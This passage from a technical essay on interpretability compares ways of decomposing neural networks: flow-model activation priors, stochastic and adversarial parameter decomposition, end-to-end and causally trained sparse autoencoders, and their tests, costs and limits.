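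However, a manifold does not determine which units represent it. A GLP could represent the same curve with one meta-neuron that varies along its whole length or with many that each respond to a short segment. As with any denoising loss, the flow-matching loss would be the same for both if they gave the same velocity.

The reply also does not distinguish the causes of an activation from its effects. The text and the earlier layers produce the activation, so a perfect GLP must capture their influence on its distribution. The later layers influence that distribution only indirectly, through the training of the whole network. A larger GLP would estimate the distribution better, but the GLP would still be the same for the two networks described earlier, which have identical activations but different outputs.

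*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow model on activations paired with written descriptions of behaviour, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, the method uses the flow model to move it part of the way towards noise, conditioned on a description of its current behaviour, and then back, conditioned on a description of the desired behaviour. The descriptions provide information about which differences between activations the model should learn, much as data from different interventions did in the theorems of Varici and colleagues. Researchers control the edit by choosing the descriptions, not by changing the flow model's hidden units.

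*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow to move ordinary activations towards steered ones, without fitting a density. Training runs the later layers on the moved activation and scores the text that the model predicts. On concepts absent from training, the flow scored 1.015 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting the model. The loss does not reward realistic activations, so good steering with a flow model is not, by itself, evidence that a density contains the model's variables.

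### An intervention on meta-neurons

A direct test would change a meta-neuron and run Llama on the result. None of the experiments on flow models described here does this, and Hinjos and Urcelay list holding a meta-neuron at a chosen value as future work. For the baseball unit, the test could go as follows:

1. Take a prompt about a basketball player and add noise to the activation at the player's name.
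2. Denoise it twice from the same noisy starting point, once normally and once with the baseball unit held at its value for a baseball player.
3. Run Llama's later layers on both results. If Llama uses the variable, its answer about the player's sport should change to baseball, while its answer about the player's nationality should stay the same.

Comparing two denoised activations removes the bias from denoising itself. The researcher should also hold other meta-neurons at values that move the activation equally far, to check whether any disturbance of that size changes the answer. The noise level matters too, because a unit that decodes baseball at t = 0.1 may respond to something broader at t = 0.5.

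Even a success would need careful interpretation, because Llama does not contain the meta-neuron. It receives only a changed activation, and that change may mix several variables, like the "giraffe" direction in the drawing network. A stricter test would also look for changes of the same size that don't affect the meta-neuron's value. If those changes switch the sport just as often, Llama is responding to something other than the quantity the meta-neuron computes.

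The nearest existing experiment shows why decoding scores cannot replace this test. Hinjos and Urcelay held SAE features at high values while ESM-2 generated proteins, with and without a GLP correction. Their best detector was a feature for zinc fingers, a structural motif, with an F1 score of 0.907 (a measure of detection accuracy whose maximum is 1). Holding this feature high never produced a zinc finger, but holding the helix feature high increased the number of proteins with helices. The failure may be due as much to the nature of proteins as to the feature, because a zinc finger requires distant parts of the chain to fit together, while a helix depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids.

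## What changes when the noise passes through the model?

If a researcher disturbs the activation, runs the later layers on the result and scores the output, the training loss depends on the readout F. For small disturbances it does so in a simple way. Let J_F(h) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector e to the activation changes the output by about J_F(h)e, so

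‖F(h + e) − F(h)‖² ≈ ‖J_F(h)e‖²

The denoiser's Jacobian from earlier sections depended on the density of the data and the noise, whereas J_F depends on the weights of the later layers. Random noise of variance s² along a direction d of length 1 adds s²‖J_F(h)d‖² to the loss on average. This is zero if changes along d don't affect the later layers' output, however much the activations vary along d. A loss that compares activations is instead ‖e‖² for a disturbance e, whatever its direction.

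For a language model, the loss is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For small disturbances, this loss also depends only on J_F(h)e.

### The two coordinates again

This changes the result for the network that outputs h₂ (variance 0.25) and does not use h₁ (variance 4). A dictionary with one linear feature again receives noise of variance 1 on each coordinate, but its target is now the output. If it keeps h₂, the best weight is 0.2 and the remaining error is 0.25 × 1/1.25 = 0.20. If it keeps h₁, its best prediction is the mean of h₂, and the error is 0.25. Training therefore selects h₂, whereas it selected h₁ when the target was the activation.

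The new target causes this reversal, and the noise weakens it. Without noise, keeping h₂ would leave no error, so its advantage over h₁ would be 0.25 instead of 0.05.

Gradients of the output can also guide an SAE without noise. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) used these gradients to help choose which k features are active on each input. This makes the SAE less likely to drop a small activation that strongly affects the output. At a given sparsity, the resulting SAEs' reconstructions disturbed the model less than those of ordinary SAEs, and their features were on average better for steering.

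The Jacobian is a limited guide to what the model uses. It describes only small changes, whereas removing a whole component is a much larger one. On the plateaus found in GPT-2, the output hardly responds to small changes in any direction. The Jacobian also doesn't determine which axes to choose in a plane when the output depends equally on every direction in it.

Scoring the model's output on a whole reconstruction does not determine the axes either. The property and object dictionaries for coloured shapes produce the same reconstruction ĥ, and therefore the same F(ĥ). A loss can distinguish the dictionaries only if it disturbs their parts separately.

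### Random masks on pieces of the weights

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) disturbs the parts separately, but its parts are pieces of the network's weights, not features of its activations.

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ. Each is a matrix of rank one, which measures its input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computation in superposition. A penalty keeps their sum close to W.
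2. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent for that input, and 0 means that removing any part of it should make no difference.
3. A random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, turns the importance into a mask m = g + (1 − g)r. The mask is therefore uniform between g and 1. If g is 0.95, it removes at most 5% of the subcomponent.
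4. The method multiplies every subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the altered weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. A second loss does the same for one layer at a time.
5. A further penalty on the sum of |g|^p, for some positive p, pushes the importances down. Training lowers g until the damage to the output outweighs the saving.

The two-coordinate network shows how these losses interact. Suppose one matrix passes both coordinates on, with a subcomponent for each. Masking the h₁ subcomponent never changes the output, so its importance falls to 0. Masking the h₂ subcomponent raises the loss by (1 − g)² × 0.25/3 on average. If the penalty is 0.01g and g is the same for every input, the best value of g is 0.94. Two subcomponents that shared h₂ would both need a high importance, so the penalty also favours giving h₂ a subcomponent of its own.

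SPD uses random masks to test whether the network can do without every subcomponent marked as unimportant. It also tests partial removals and removals of only some of these subcomponents. This matters when two contributions cancel, because removing both would leave the output unchanged even if the network depended on each to offset the other. SPD does not involve recovering a clean activation from a noisy one, so the noise no longer teaches a density and the theorems about scores do not apply.

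### Known mechanisms in toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks whose mechanisms they knew or could largely work out. Two were toy models of superposition like those of Elhage and colleagues, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and the other with 40 features in 10. In both, the subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true ones.

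The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, in the middle of each network. A dictionary could split such a layer into ever finer features. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix but used only two, matching the matrix's two dimensions. Splitting the matrix further would not have reduced the loss, because the pieces have to add up to the original weights.

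A harder network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x). SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It divided the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were nearly always important together, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism. An earlier method from the same group had found about 100 separate mechanisms in the second matrix. The researchers now think the earlier answer was wrong, but they had not been sure which answer to expect, so this part of the result is an argument for their interpretation rather than a check against a known answer.

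SPD also found functions spread over two or three layers, but the results in these deeper networks depended on the random seed. When the weight of the importance penalty was too low, several subcomponents served one function, and when it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the output got worse.

### Replacing chance with an adversary

Random masks worked less well on a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) kept most of SPD but added adversarial masks, and called the new method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). An optimiser uses gradient ascent to find masks that make the output error as large as possible, changing only the parts of the masks that the predicted importances leave free. VPD also penalises one subcomponent that is important half the time more heavily than two that are each important a quarter of the time.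 This discourages a single subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes.

They use an adversary mainly because an average over random masks can hide a serious fault. Suppose 100 subcomponents are marked as unimportant, and on some input half of them contribute +1 to an output and half contribute −1, for a total of 0. Independent uniform masks typically change this total by about 2.9, but a mask that keeps the positive contributions and removes the negative ones changes it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when decompositions were trained without an adversary, some masks made the reconstruction worse than random.

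A decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs even if it is only a lookup table. For every input, the table has a component that reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as important only there. One more component makes the sum equal the original weights. Using only the important component gives perfect outputs, yet the table can be built without looking inside the network. The table fails once the other components may be partly present, because they interfere.

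The same example with +1 and −1 also shows why an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. In superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little interference, which an adversary could combine into a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise faults that damage many inputs, rather than masks tuned to the quirks of a single input. During training, their adversary therefore keeps its masks from batch to batch and improves them in three small steps each time. For evaluation, it must use the same set of masks for every text in a batch.

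They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 were important at any one position in the text. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the subcomponents present, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the important subcomponents. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so by this measure, keeping only the important subcomponents loses substantial ability.

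### Is random noise enough?

To test the effect of the adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it, changing nothing else. The decomposition trained with the adversary predicted text better, especially when the masks left little of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in place. One likely explanation is that independent random masks almost never come close to removing all of these subcomponents. With 10,000 uniform masks, the average strength nearly always lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

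*[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced the work, reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for correctly identifying which subcomponents produced particular outputs. In the researchers' view, this casts doubt on most other methods of finding the active part of a network, which use random ablations or remove as much as they can without changing the output.

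Random masks were enough to recover the mechanisms of small toy networks, but they left serious faults in a small language model. However, the comparison rests on one control run on one model, and VPD still uses random masks for half of its output-matching loss. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the random masks keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating too much on the worst cases.

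The adversary does not remove all the faults either. It could move the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 with 80 steps, and 40.2 with 320 steps. Some combinations of subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore still change the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the decomposition less robust than it should be, but they do not know how much robustness is necessary.

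### A comparison with transcoders

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input using a few active features. They replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active pieces, VPD raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting the pieces. But VPD was trained on the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct activations layer by layer.

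VPD lost its general advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the output. The transcoders' scores then depended heavily on whether the test matched their training. One version of the test gives each transcoder the input its layer would have in the original model, and the other gives it an input that contains the errors of the earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in prediction loss for transcoders that each serve one layer.

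| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the model, so a good match at the output is weak evidence that a replacement works the way the original does. VPD's scores were steadier, presumably because its masks expose it to many kinds of damage and every masked version still has the original network's design.

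The number of subcomponents VPD used also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied by a factor of eight. The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The older methods learn more consistent directions across training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction with its closest counterpart from another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for VPD, 0.44 for single-layer transcoders trained on the output, and 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained on activations. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Finding the same directions in every run also doesn't prove that the network uses them, since the dictionary that keeps h₁ in the two-coordinate example would be the same in every run.

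### Matching the output without noise

SAEs trained to preserve the model's output came before these methods. Their training adds no noise, so the only disturbance is the SAE's own reconstruction error. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model on it, and trained the SAE to keep the output distribution the same.

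With the same number of active features, these end-to-end SAEs raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. In one comparison with nearly equal loss, an end-to-end SAE used 27.5 active features per position, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary one. An ordinary SAE therefore uses much of its capacity for patterns that have little effect on the output, which is expected if it describes both the data and the computation.

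But the activations in later layers moved much further from their original values, which suggests the model computed similar outputs in a different way. The features also differed greatly between random seeds. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes in the later layers' activations. This version needed 36.8 active features, kept the computation much closer to the original and learned similar features from one seed to the next.

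In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs normally, then used a mixture of activation and output losses for only the last 25 million tokens. This final stage removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss and usually matched full end-to-end training. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. If so, much of the reduction in prediction loss from end-to-end training may not require very different features.

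For SAEs with ReLU encoders, the final stage improved SAEBench scores on RAVEL and sparse probing but lowered the score on SCR. Only RAVEL depends on the model's answers, so its improvement, which can't come from noise, is some evidence that training on the output helps with causal use.

Researchers are still developing methods that start from the output. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the last layer's features to preserve the output distribution, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's features to predict the next layer's.

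### Training for causal effect in formal languages

A loss can also directly encourage features whose changes have orderly effects. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tried this after finding interpretable features that seemed to have no effect. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions written operator-first, and a simple fragment of English.

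In the arithmetic model, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this feature to determine when to stop, setting it to a high value should have made the model finish after one more expression. Menon and colleagues set it to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. In each of the four examples they print, the model still produced the correct number of expressions, which ranged from one to eight. Changing a feature for adjectives in the English model also had no visible effect on the output.

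They then added a causal term to the SAE's loss. It takes the feature values z and z′ at two similar positions in a sequence and mixes them in a random proportion λ. If G(z) is the model's output when it continues from the features z, the term is

‖G(λz + (1 − λ)z′) − (λG(z) + (1 − λ)G(z′))‖²

With this term, they found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the predicted effects. Raising the adjective feature, for example, made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. But when the change in the output was large, far fewer of the model's sentences were grammatical.

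The term rewards features whose effects add up, so it favours parts of the computation that are close to linear. In this grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb fixes the possible next words wherever it appears. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so the model needs attention, which is far from linear, to work out the possible next words. Menon and colleagues found no causal features for nouns, or in the bracket and arithmetic models, where the computation relies more on attention. Running the disturbance through the model gave the features causal effects, but the form of the loss limited which features training could find.

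### Does the test repeat the training?

All these methods can be criticised as circular, because a decomposition trained to preserve the output under ablation should be expected to do well on ablation tests. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network ought to account for its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This justifies the training target, but the ablation score still isn't independent evidence, as the transcoders that compensated for each other's errors show.

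Testing predictions about things the training loss does not measure gives better evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a pair of subcomponents that had the largest weights, were important most often and interacted most strongly over short distances in the text. The pair therefore seemed to direct attention to the most recent tokens, across several attention heads (the units into which an attention layer is divided). Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. VPD's loss compares final outputs and has no term for attention patterns, so training did not guarantee this result.

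They also edited by hand one subcomponent that was important where the model was about to complete an emoticon. They changed the subcomponent's output so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A conventional method, which trained a small addition to the same weight matrix on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, the conventional method did better on nearby text but worse on the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they chose a favourable case.

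*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results by restricting training to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. These tests are small, but a decomposition that only preserved the model's outputs could have failed them.

### Dependence on the data

Using the readout does not free these methods from the data, because they measure importance only on the inputs they see. Suppose a matrix passes colour and shape, each coded as ±1, to two separate circuits. One natural decomposition has a subcomponent for each property, and every object needs both. But the matrix is also the sum of these two subcomponents:

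A(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

B(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2)

On a red square or a blue circle, x₁ and x₂ are equal, so B contributes nothing. On the other two objects, A contributes nothing. Each object therefore needs only one subcomponent, and the importance penalty favours A and B over colour and shape, even though the later circuits use colour and shape separately. No random or adversarial mask can reveal the problem, because the unused subcomponent contributes nothing whether or not it is masked.

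The result changes if the data also contain colours without a shape and shapes without a colour, coded as (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Each of these inputs needs only one subcomponent if the subcomponents represent the properties, but two if they are A and B. If these inputs outnumber the four original objects, the penalty is lower for the property subcomponents. A loss that includes the readout can thus exclude variables that the network ignores, but the choice between two descriptions of the variables it does use may still depend on which combinations occur in the data.

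### Cost and scale

Running the model during training takes a lot of computation. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary ones. Karvonen gives an example in which collecting the activations for six SAEs would take up to 48 times as much computation, partly because the SAEs could no longer share recorded activations.

VPD needs even more compute. Its training processed about 13 billion tokens, and each step runs the masked model several times. Based on its stated dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the matrices it helps to explain.

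The models are also small. The largest one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters, although the announcement of VPD describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Network size could affect the results as well as the compute required, since random masks were adequate for the toy networks but not for this one.

A reader of the announcement raised the related concern that the method looks for components that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on a large share of them. VPD can represent frequently active components to some extent, since the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. But when several subcomponents are nearly always important together, the penalty no longer favours one way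 of dividing them over another. In SPD's toy network with 50 neurons, the method found the group of 50 subcomponents in the output matrix but had no basis for choosing individual variables within it, so the subcomponents did not line up with any particular set of directions.
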